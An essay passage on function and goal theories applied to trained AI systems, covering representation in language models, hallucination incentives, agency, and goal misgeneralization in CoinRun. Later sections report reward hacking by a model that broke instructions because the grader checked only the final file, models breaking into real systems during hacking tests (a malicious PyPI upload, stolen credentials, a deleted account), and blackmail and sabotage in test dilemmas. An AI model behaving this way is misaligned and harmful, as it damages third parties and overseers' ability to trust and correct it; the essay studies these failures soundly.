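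Neander looks instead at what the detector responds to. Selection can only favour a disposition that a system has, and the frog's visual system isn't sensitive to nutrition. On her view the signal therefore represents something small, dark and moving, and the kimu's state represents red. The frog's signal can still be wrong, since a frog with damage to part of its brain, the thalamus, may snap at an experimenter's hand or at its own legs. The frog also responds to the light that reaches its eye, but Neander argues that the signal doesn't represent the light, because selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round.

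A scientist who wants to know how the frog's eye and brain pick out a target needs Neander's description, while Millikan's explains why a frog that fills its stomach with pellets has failed.

### Predicting the next word

Pretraining is the stage of training in which a language model learns to predict text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the higher the probability it assigns to the actual next token, the lower its loss. The model's internal activity as it processes a text consists of vectors, or long lists of numbers.

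Researchers can often train a simple program, called a probe, to read facts about the world from these vectors. Goldstein and Levinstein treat such results as compelling evidence that the vectors carry information about the world. But the information a state carries doesn't settle what it represents. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neuron in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one. The neuron carries information about an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a small piece of texture. Similarly, a vector that carries information about Paris also carries information about how people use the word "Paris".

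These can come apart. Suppose that the training text completes the sentence "The capital of Australia is" 1,000 times, 600 times with "Sydney" and 400 times with "Canberra", which is correct. If the model gives "Sydney" a probability of *p* and "Canberra" the rest, its average loss is

−0.6 ln *p* − 0.4 ln(1 − *p*)

The loss is lowest, at about 0.67, when *p* is 0.6. A model that gave "Canberra" a probability of 90% would have a loss of about 1.42, so training would lower that probability, even though "Canberra" is the correct answer.

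In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" would be giving a false answer while correctly predicting what people write. Williams concludes that the task of a model with only pretraining is to produce probable text.

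Millikan's approach seems to favour the view that a language model's internal states represent words rather than the world. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* (2026), Mallory applies a consumer-based theory to one method of producing word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words. He concludes that these vectors describe the contexts in which words appear. Neander's rule about means and ends also favours this view. The frog responds to light as a means of responding to flies, whereas a text predictor that kept track of cities would do so as a means of predicting words.

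### A model of a board game

However, a means can have a function of its own, as the heart's contraction does. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) use this idea to argue that even pretraining can select states for tracking the world. The problem is how a model's vectors could be about anything outside language, regardless of how human readers interpret its output. For a state to be about something in the world, they require that it carry information about that thing, possibly through a long chain of writers and readers, and that it was selected because it carries that information.

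One argument is that a language model may predict text better by working out the situation the text describes. There are far more ways of describing a situation than there are situations, and a model with limited capacity can't store every sentence.

Their best evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a model trained only to predict moves in written records of Othello games. The model never received the rules or a picture of the board. Neel Nanda and colleagues found directions in its internal activity that corresponded to whether each square was empty, held one of the current player's pieces or held one of the opponent's. When they altered the activity so that an opponent's piece became the current player's, the model's predictions changed to match the altered board. So the model uses this information, and the natural explanation is that it came to represent the board because doing so helped with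 prediction.

Othello is a special case, though, because a list of moves fixes the position of every piece, even if nobody ever played the game on a real board. The state of the board therefore can't vary independently of a certain complicated property of the list of moves, whereas Canberra and "Sydney" can differ. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that pretraining may select for tracking the world in limited domains. In a 2026 post for the Brains Blog, they call this their more tentative argument and add that a model's states might represent features of the world that don't match any human concept.

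### Maps inside the model

Some researchers look for evidence in structural correspondence, where relations among internal states mirror relations among things outside the system. In a rat's brain, for example, cells that respond to neighbouring places tend to be active together, so the pattern of activity is rather like a map. Language models contain similar patterns. Williams describes one study in which similarities among the vectors for colour words roughly matched similarities among the colours, and another in which activity along certain directions followed the order of historical events.

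He warns that such correspondences are too easy to find to show representation by themselves. Distances between points in a frog's neural activity might, by sheer chance, match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. For Williams, a correspondence counts only if the system exploits it, which requires two things:

1. Later processing is sensitive to the internal relations.
2. The system's success at its task depends on how well those relations match the things outside.

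There is some evidence that models meet the first condition. Jack Merullo and colleagues found that models answered a question about Poland's capital by adding a vector to their internal activity, which changed the output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector while the model was processing "China" moved the output towards "Beijing". The method had no effect in 37% of cases.

The second condition is harder to test, because the structure of language partly matches the structure of the world. The model may be exploiting a correspondence between its vectors and the way people use colour words, and that usage would match the colours only because people use the words to describe them. To separate the two possibilities, Williams proposes adjusting a model's vectors to fit either the real relations between countries and capitals or the most common pairings in text, and seeing which change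 improves performance more. Australia and Nigeria would be useful cases, since people may mention them more often with Sydney and Lagos than with their capitals.

Chen and colleagues came close to running Williams's test. They found that pushing a model's activity away from a city's true coordinates made it much worse at naming the city's country, while pushing it towards them helped slightly. But they didn't compare this with adjustments that fitted the statistics of text. They also scored the answers by whether they were true, although the models had only been pretrained. Williams argues that if a model's task is to produce probable text, the right measure is whether its answers become more or less probable. His test is still the most useful proposal here, because it could show that a model with a purely linguistic task relies on a map of the world to perform it.

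### True answers and answers that people believe

Most chatbots also go through preference tuning, in which people compare pairs of answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Coelho Mollo and Millière base their main argument on this process. If judges always choose the more accurate answer, internal states that help the model produce accurate answers will persist because they carry information about the world. Carrying that information can be their function even if the model sometimes makes mistakes, because function depends on what the states were selected to do, not how often they succeed.

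Grindrod finds it odd that a relatively minor stage of training could determine whether a model's states are about the world, when pretraining accounts for most of what the model can do. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that having impressive abilities is separate from having states with meaning. Many simple organisms have states that represent things, and a complicated system could have remarkable abilities without such states. The reply is fair, because a short stage of training can introduce a new standard of success.

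*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, raises a more serious objection. It accepts the same general theory of representation but differs on what training selects for. On its account, states that come from pretraining represent which words occur together, and fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs, as people express these in text and in their judgements of the model's answers.

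A comparison with the frog supports this objection, because what the judges believe, rather than what is true, has the role in training that food has for the frog. A pellet that looks exactly like a fly doesn't nourish a frog, so it does nothing to preserve the habit of snapping, whereas a false answer that a judge believes earns the same reward as a true one. Suppose judges compare 1,000 pairs of answers and choose the false answer in 50 of them because they share its mistake. All 1,000 choices push the model towards what the judges believe, but only 950 push it towards the truth.

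Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the judges' beliefs are mostly true because of how the world is, so the world still helps to explain the rewards. But in the 50 cases where the judges are mistaken, the rewards follow their beliefs rather than the truth.

Millikan's derived functions give Coelho Mollo and Millière a better defence. Developers use preference tuning partly to make answers accurate, so the internal states that tuning produces can have the derived function of helping the model answer accurately, even where the judges were mistaken. In the same way, a network trained with the wrong labels still had the function of identifying food. This defence works only if the developers were aiming for accuracy. It also makes the model depend on human purposes more than Coelho Mollo and Millière might like, although building something for a purpose is different from reading a meaning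 into what it produces.

The ICML paper also argues that a system can understand things without having states directed at the world. If so, this dispute matters less than its participants think.

Florin Cojocariu, a philosophy student at the University of Bucharest, thinks that the comparison with animals fails altogether. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (published in 2026 in a journal issue dated 2023), Cojocariu points out that a frog with a bad fly detector goes hungry itself. A language model's training selects for language that people judge acceptable, and those people are the ones in touch with the world, so the model's link with the world depends on theirs. The frog's detector also responds to the fly in front of it and stops when the fly has gone. Fires are among the distant causes of a model's weights, but they don't control what the model does now.

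Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. Their use of words soon changes, because "outside" now means a place where they would die. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on new text.

The example shows that the model doesn't track changes in its surroundings, but it doesn't show that its states were never about the world. A settler who woke from a long sleep and thought he was still on Earth might give the same bad advice, and his thoughts would certainly be about air. Having a borrowed function doesn't seem to be a defect either, since the brown of a chameleon's skin has one. Cojocariu's criticism is stronger when he asks what training selects for, and on that point it is close to the ICML paper's.

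Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a strange consequence of relying on history. Suppose one model is pretrained and then preference-tuned, while another is only pretrained but ends up with the same weights by an extraordinary coincidence. Some of the first model's states would represent things in the world, even though the identical states in the second would not. As with Swampman, no test of the models could reveal the difference, and they would make the same mistakes.

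### Fabricated answers

Language models sometimes cite articles that nobody wrote. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, a 2023 paper, gives a statistical argument that a model that predicts text well should fabricate at some rate even under ideal conditions. An invented title therefore isn't necessarily a failure when judged only as a prediction. The paper also notes that developers have increasingly used later training to reduce the rate.

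The problem has continued all the same. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to training and testing that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, as many exams do. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that has narrowed a poet's birthplace down to four equally likely towns scores an average of 0.25 points by guessing and none by saying it doesn't know. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, guessing would lose an average of 0.5 points. With a penalty of *k* points, guessing improves the average score only if the chance of being right is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*).

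Under this scoring, a wrong guess earns no more than an admission of ignorance, so the habit of guessing persists through training because some guesses are right, not because others are false. Similarly, the male hoverfly's habit of chasing persists because some of the things he chases are females. By this standard, a wrong guess is a failure but not a malfunction, because the disposition behind it is working as it did when it produced correct ones.

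If the judges can't tell an invented reference from a real one, however, the invented reference itself earns a reward, and convincing the judge explains the model's later behaviour. Such an answer is a complete success by the standard of the rewards, but a failure by the developers' standard if they trained the model to give people accurate information. An addict's drug-seeking similarly succeeds by one standard and fails by another.

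Whether to call this failure a malfunction depends on its cause. If a model gives a wrong answer because its training text never mentioned the poet, supplying a biography might correct it, which suggests that the model lacked information it needed and wasn't defective. But the model could have said "I don't know" without the biography, so inventing a birthplace is a defect relative to its developers' purpose, even though every copy has it and the training ran as planned. Brakes that fail because of an error in the drawings are defective in the same sense. Kalai and colleagues propose correcting the design by changing how existing tests score uncertain answers.

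*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, proposes to ignore training history and start from what people want the system to do. A system has a *deployment function* if people design, deploy or use it for something, and a component has one if it contributes to the system's function. The engineers needn't know how the component works. On this view, the minerals that make Roman concrete last well in seawater had a function in it, even though the Romans knew nothing about them. A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions would also fail whenever it gave a false answer, whatever its training rewarded.

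This account suits researchers who want to find and fix the causes of errors, and it treats two models with identical weights alike if people use them in the same way. But if a component has a function only because it contributes, one that contributes nothing has no function to fail at. Cummins's account has the same problem with a diseased heart. According to the abstract, a component malfunctions when it fails to make its "characteristic contribution", and the obvious way to identify that contribution is to look at what such components did before.

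If users' purposes determine function, a component's function can also change quickly. A student who asks a chatbot for a source wants a real one, while a novelist may want the title of an imaginary treatise. The same component could therefore malfunction in one conversation and work perfectly in the next, with no change to the model. Millikan could treat the function as relational, like that of the chameleon's colouring mechanism. The model's function would then be to supply whatever the request calls for, so an invented title would be right for the novelist and wrong for the student.

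## From functions to goals in trained systems

A heart can succeed or fail at pumping without pursuing a goal, but a dog that digs under a fence to reach a rabbit is pursuing one. We can judge the dog's digging, waiting and running by whether they help it get the rabbit, so the standard applies to what the whole animal does over several minutes.

A system whose parts have functions doesn't necessarily have a goal. A washing machine and all its parts have functions, but the machine doesn't pursue clean clothes the way a dog pursues a rabbit, because it doesn't try another tap if the water is off. Butlin thinks that whether a system has goals depends on what kind of learning shaped it.

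### Learning from later rewards

AlexNet learned to label pictures by supervised learning, in which the feedback gives the correct output for each input. The label it gives to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is a number, called the reward, and the system's output affects the situation it faces next. An output that brings no reward now may therefore be the best one because it allows more reward later.

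On Butlin's theory, a system is an agent, and so has goals, if and only if:

1. Learning helps to explain why it gives some of its outputs in response to particular inputs.
2. Information about how outputs affect later inputs influences this learning, whose function is to bring about a particular kind of feedback over whole episodes of interaction.

Suppose a simple game begins in a room with an apple and a door. Taking the apple earns 1 point and ends the game. Going through the door earns nothing, but behind it is a chest, and opening the chest earns 10 points and ends the game. A method called Q-learning keeps an estimate, for each action in each situation, of how much reward will follow. After each action it calculates an error:

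error = reward + γ × (estimate for the best next action) − (old estimate for this action)

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9, every estimate starts at 0, and the method corrects half of the error each time. When the system first opens the chest, the error is 10, so the estimate for opening it rises to 5. The next time the system goes through the door, it gets no reward, but the best next action now has an estimate of 5. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for the door rises to 2.25. The estimate for the apple can never exceed 1, so the system now prefers the door.

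Going through the door has never earned a point by itself. The system goes through it because of the chest, and we can see this only by looking at the whole sequence. Butlin therefore attributes goals to whole systems, and functions to features such as combinations of weights.

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) uses DQN as his main example of an agent. DQN is a 2015 system that combined Q-learning with a neural network and played Atari video games about as well as people do. He also includes systems that learn a model of their surroundings and use it to look ahead, and argues that these may even act for reasons.

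Butlin's theory excludes some learners that seem to have goals. Suppose a system repeatedly chooses between two slot machines and learns which pays more. Butlin says such systems are generally not agents, because their choices don't change the situation they face next. But a rat that learns which of two levers gives food is plainly trying to get food, even if pressing a lever changes nothing else. Butlin could answer that the rat's goal comes from the rest of its life, in which it has learned to follow smells and search for things, whereas a system that has only chosen between slot machines has no such history.

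### Frozen systems and copies

Engineers often stop a system's training once it performs well enough, then use it with fixed weights. A frozen DQN can no longer learn, but Butlin still counts it as an agent, because its outputs result from the right kind of learning. For the same reason, he thinks a system becomes an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what it does.

Butlin reaches a different verdict about a supervised copy. Suppose engineers record what the frozen player does in each situation, then train a second network by supervised learning to give the same outputs. The two systems behave identically, but Butlin says only the original has goals. The copy's training did not depend on later rewards, so it would have learned to lose just as readily if the recorded player had kept losing.

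This argument seems to imply that an exact duplicate of the frozen player would have no goals, which would be an odd thing to say. If the engineers copied the player's weights onto another computer, the copying would take no account of rewards either. Butlin could reply that the duplicate's history includes the frozen player's training. But the supervised copy's history includes that training too, since the recorded moves are in its training data because they led to high scores.

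Millikan's theory handles the case better. The second network's moves are copies of the first's, which survived because they earned points, so earning points is one of their functions too. Whether the second network also has a goal depends on whether we require it to have done the learning itself. How each network learned would matter if the game changed and each resumed its own kind of training. The first could find better moves by trying them, whereas the second would need new moves to imitate.

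### Language models since 2022

In 2022 Butlin concluded that language models that have only been pretrained are not agents. During pretraining, a model's guess at the next word doesn't affect the text it sees next, so it can't learn to choose words for their effects on later inputs. When people later use the model to write paragraphs, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, but it hasn't been trained to exploit this.

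The verdict still seems right for those models, but many models now go through reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment that describes some of this training. In certain tasks, a model operates a simulated computer or website, where a click changes what appears on the screen next and an early step can make a later one possible. By Butlin's criterion, a model trained in this way has goals, at least when it does the kinds of things this training shaped. So the same model might pursue a goal when it repairs a program but not when it completes a nursery rhyme.

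LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* cites a 2024 paper by Margaret Li and colleagues for the similar view that reinforcement learning moves a model away from faithfully predicting human text and towards behaving as a coherent agent.

The earlier training still matters. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* describes training several language models in a maze. Punished routes produced a pattern of internal activity that made words about failure and impossibility more likely on unrelated tasks. The paper presents evidence that the pattern existed before the maze training, as part of an estimate of how well the system is doing relative to its goals. This resembles Dretske's bird, which had a visual state for red pellets before learning put that state in control of pecking.

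### Accounts that look at behaviour

Butlin's theory requires us to know how a system learned. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, try to manage with behaviour alone. They compare two descriptions of a system. A *device* responds to its inputs by a fixed rule, while an *agent* acts to achieve some goal, apart from occasional random errors. If the two descriptions are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

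P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

One test of the method used a triangle that moved around a grid containing four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description made its route about 940 times as probable as the device description did, so the probability that it was an agent was about 99.9%. When it ran in circles, the device description explained its route much better. The triangle also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon that it could have reached in 36, because a simple rule would have been even less likely to get it there.

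The method gives the supervised copy and its original the same status, which is an advantage if Butlin's distinction between them is doubtful. But it may count AlexNet as an agent, since "it tries to label pictures correctly" is much shorter than a list of its weights. The method also handles systematic mistakes poorly. A male hoverfly chases pebbles because they resemble females, so a description that allows only random errors will fit his behaviour badly.

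Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that the method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to block a pipe behaves exactly as it would if it were trying to stop the water. They define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. The rock isn't an agent by this definition, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

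One of their examples is a mouse on ice between two squares, one of which contains cheese. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If someone changes the odds so that the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse learns this, it will start heading left.

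A thermostat wouldn't adapt if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat isn't an agent by itself, but that it forms one together with the process that created it. They draw a similar conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. In their view, the training process is an agent, but the trained system usually isn't once it stops learning, which is the opposite of Butlin's verdict. Although their definition doesn't mention history, applying it to simple systems often means looking at how they came about.

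A frozen language model can adapt more readily than a frozen game player. If a user tells it that a command now deletes files instead of listing them, it may stop using the command at once. It could then be an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition without further training.

None of these tests is yet standard. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) say there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems. They suggest combining behavioural tests with an examination of a model's internal representations.

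### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. When the researchers moved it, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, though they were still good at getting past obstacles. The researchers call this kind of failure *goal misgeneralization* and were the first to demonstrate it experimentally.

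The number of coins collected would not have made the problem obvious. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with moved coins, while a simple program that kept moving right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50%. The agent's small advantage probably came from avoiding monsters and holes. In one level, with the coin visible behind it, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely.

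Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving right. They made the end wall permeable, and all 114 times the agent reached it, the agent went through and kept going. Yet the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The part that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward had learned different substitutes for the coin.

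The theories of function differ on what this agent's goal is. Most were not meant for whole trained systems, so the table extends them.

| Account | Question it asks | The agent's goal | Running past a moved coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | Which effect of past behaviour explains why training preserved it? | Getting the coin | Failure |
| Statistical | What do such agents typically achieve in the reference class? | In the training levels, both getting the coin and reaching the right end; in levels with moved coins, reaching the right end | Depends on the reference class |
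| Capacity | What can the agent reliably do now? | Reaching the right end | Success |
| Mixed | What does the agent do robustly that feedback has also stabilised? | Getting a coin at the right end | No clear verdict |

The historical answer relies on the difference between selection for and selection of. Getting the coin and reaching the right end always went together in training, but only the coin triggered the reward. Moving right also has a function, because it got the agent to the coin, but that function depended on a Normal condition that is now missing.

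The statistical answer is less complete than it looks in the table. Boorse defines a part's function by its contribution to goals that the organism already has, such as survival. A game-playing agent doesn't need to survive outside the game, so someone would have to say what counts as its goal before applying Boorse's definition.

On the mixed account, the agent reached coins robustly in one sense, since it did so in thousands of levels with different obstacles, but it had no such success when the coin was moved. Shea might reasonably say that the range of conditions was too narrow to settle what the agent should do in that case.

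Even a complete record of rewards can leave the goal indeterminate. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Every target in training was both yellow and a line, so the record doesn't determine whether the goal was to reach something yellow or something line-shaped.

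The capacity account's answer is clearly the best for predicting what the CoinRun agent will do next. Someone who knew only that training had rewarded getting the coin would wrongly expect the agent to turn back for it. The historical answer explains how the agent came to run right and why running past the coin is a failure. But a goal in the historical sense is not necessarily what guides a system's behaviour in new conditions.

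Knowing the history also helps to correct the behaviour. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level could reach coins anywhere in a level.

Armstrong and colleagues used a different method that needed no rewards in the new levels. Their program compared the old and new levels and produced two hypotheses about what earned the reward. A person chose between two pictures, one for each hypothesis, and the agent then trained itself on the chosen hypothesis. It got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

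Another possible solution is to change the training objective. Suppose the coin is at the right end in 99% of levels. An agent that always runs right gets about 99% of the coins. A clumsier agent that looks for the coin gets 98%, wherever the coin is. Training for the highest average reward favours the runner. *Regret* is the difference between the reward an agent gets and the most it could have got. The runner's regret is a whole coin in some levels, whereas the clumsier agent's average regret is at most 0.02 of a coin in any level. Minimising the worst regret therefore favours the agent that looks for the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises average reward but not when it minimises the worst expected regret. In its experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust,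 though they didn't always find the best policy.

### What designers want and what they reward

In CoinRun, the designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so. The agent later scored badly on that same reward. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from reward misspecification, in which the designers reward the wrong thing and the system scores well while doing something unintended. Exploiting such a mistake is usually called *reward hacking*.

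In an example from Claude Mythos 5's training, reported in Anthropic's assessment, the model acknowledged in its written reasoning that force-quitting and restarting a program technically broke the instructions. It went ahead after noting that the grading depended only on the final state of the file. The developers wanted the file changed without breaking the instructions, but the grader rewarded any method that produced the right file. On an account based only on feedback, the model did what its training favoured. If we include the developers' purpose, as Millikan's derived functions do, the model only partly succeeded, because it broke the instructions to produce the right file.

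A model can also learn to pursue the grader's approval. OpenAI calls this *reward-seeking* and compares it with a classifier that learns to recognise which hospital took an X-ray instead of signs of disease. It defines a reward-seeker as a model that represents the grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model may pursue approval for its own sake or to protect some other aim.

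We may be able to tell these possibilities apart by adapting Kenton and colleagues' test. Suppose we leave a task unchanged but give a model evidence that the grader will check whether the model followed the instructions. If the model follows them only when it has this evidence, its behaviour depends on the grader as well as on the task. If it follows them either way, it is probably not a reward-seeker in this respect, although one test can't rule out reward-seeking in other respects.

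Designers may also want something that a reward can't express. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that describing a purpose by a single reward number assumes that the designer can compare every pair of outcomes. If a designer thinks that happiness and justice can't be measured on one scale, no such number fully captures their purpose, so the reward differs from the intention before training begins.

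Rewarding shortcuts in training can affect a model's behaviour in quite different situations. Anthropic built a simulated cyberattack in which an honest model could not complete its task. None of eight production models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that the company had trained to be more willing to hack rewards did so in 38% of runs.

### Tests that reached real systems

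Anthropic's assessment is mainly about four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. In each test, a model had to retrieve a piece of secret information from a target machine. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which people install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was almost identical to its fictional target's, and deleted a user's account. Anthropic found no sign in any of the incidents that a model had goals beyond its assigned task or tried to hide what it was doing. It describes the problem as recklessness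 in pursuing the task and a tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing.

Many of Mythos 5's training environments were simulations, so it was usually correct to treat its surroundings as simulated during training. Anthropic suggests that this may have biased its models towards the same conclusion whenever they are unsure. If so, the case resembles that of the moved coin, because the test lacked a feature of the training conditions.

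But a mistaken belief about simulation can't be the whole explanation. When Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but generally continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also found no single cause in the model's training, and milder forms of biased reasoning didn't become more common as training went on.

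A similar experiment showed what Opus 4.7's behaviour depended on. When restarted from the original record, the model acted against the real company's system about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record showing that the company had existed for years made hardly any difference (67%). A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced the figure to about 23%, mostly harmless reading of pages, and a more forceful note from the operator reduced it to zero. The model therefore responded to evidence about permission but not to evidence that the target was real. Describing its goal as "find the secret information" would leave out its response to limits on how it could pursue that goal when they were stated clearly enough.

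Mythos 5 was unusual compared with other models. In a simulated version of the test, it did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, while seven other models did so in between 12% and 39%. Two newer ones, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. Typical behaviour isn't necessarily acceptable, just as a disease that nearly everyone has is still a disease, and Anthropic doesn't treat those rates as acceptable. The figures probably overstate how often the models would do this elsewhere, because an automated tester was trying to provoke them. The models also believed, correctly, that they were in a simulation.

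The strongest evidence about training comes from two versions of Mythos 5 that Anthropic trained from the same point midway through reinforcement learning. Anthropic released one and trained the other with more tasks designed to teach it appropriate limits. Some tasks of this kind were impossible, and the model earned a reward only if it accepted failure. The average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 10 is the worst, was about 5.2 at the starting point. It fell to 2.8 in the version with the extra tasks and to 4.1 in the released version. Anthropic now thinks leaving such tasks out was a mistake.

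### How far training carries over

Training a model to behave well on one kind of test may do little to improve its behaviour elsewhere. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using fictional dilemmas in which a model could achieve its aims by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases.

Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing to misbehave in dilemmas very similar to those in the test reduced the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%. Conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice were much less like the test, but training on them achieved the same improvement with about a twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on these conversations also did better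 on a broader assessment of behaviour.

The quality of the advice mattered. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate was 19%. They admit that they don't fully understand why some of their methods work, and that no finite set of tests can rule out harmful behaviour in other situations.

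These results show that a model's behaviour is hard to predict from the actions that training rewarded or demonstrated. Both sets of examples about the model's own dilemmas demonstrated refusing blackmail, but the set that included reasons had a much larger effect. As with the coin, a training example can fit several policies, and its other features affect which one the model learns.

Earlier stages of training can also affect a model's values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended behaviour before giving them examples to follow. Two models trained on the same examples could adopt different values if they had first been trained on different documents. The last stage of training alone would give no reason to expect this difference.

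A model's training history helps us predict its behaviour only because training shaped its weights. A model with the same weights would behave the same way even if, like Swampman, it had come about by chance. If we could test a model in every situation that mattered, we could predict what it would do without knowing its history. In practice we can test only a few, and knowing how it was trained gives us clues about the rest.

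To correct behaviour, we also need to know what the developers wanted. We can't tell that anything is wrong from the CoinRun agent's reliable run to the right or from Mythos 5's success in getting the correct file. We have to compare the result with what the developers intended, then look for the part of the training that allowed the two to differ. A capacity account can explain how the system produced the result, but it doesn't provide the standard for judging that result.

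Training a model on the test it failed can make its remaining problems harder to find. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that, in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than later models did.
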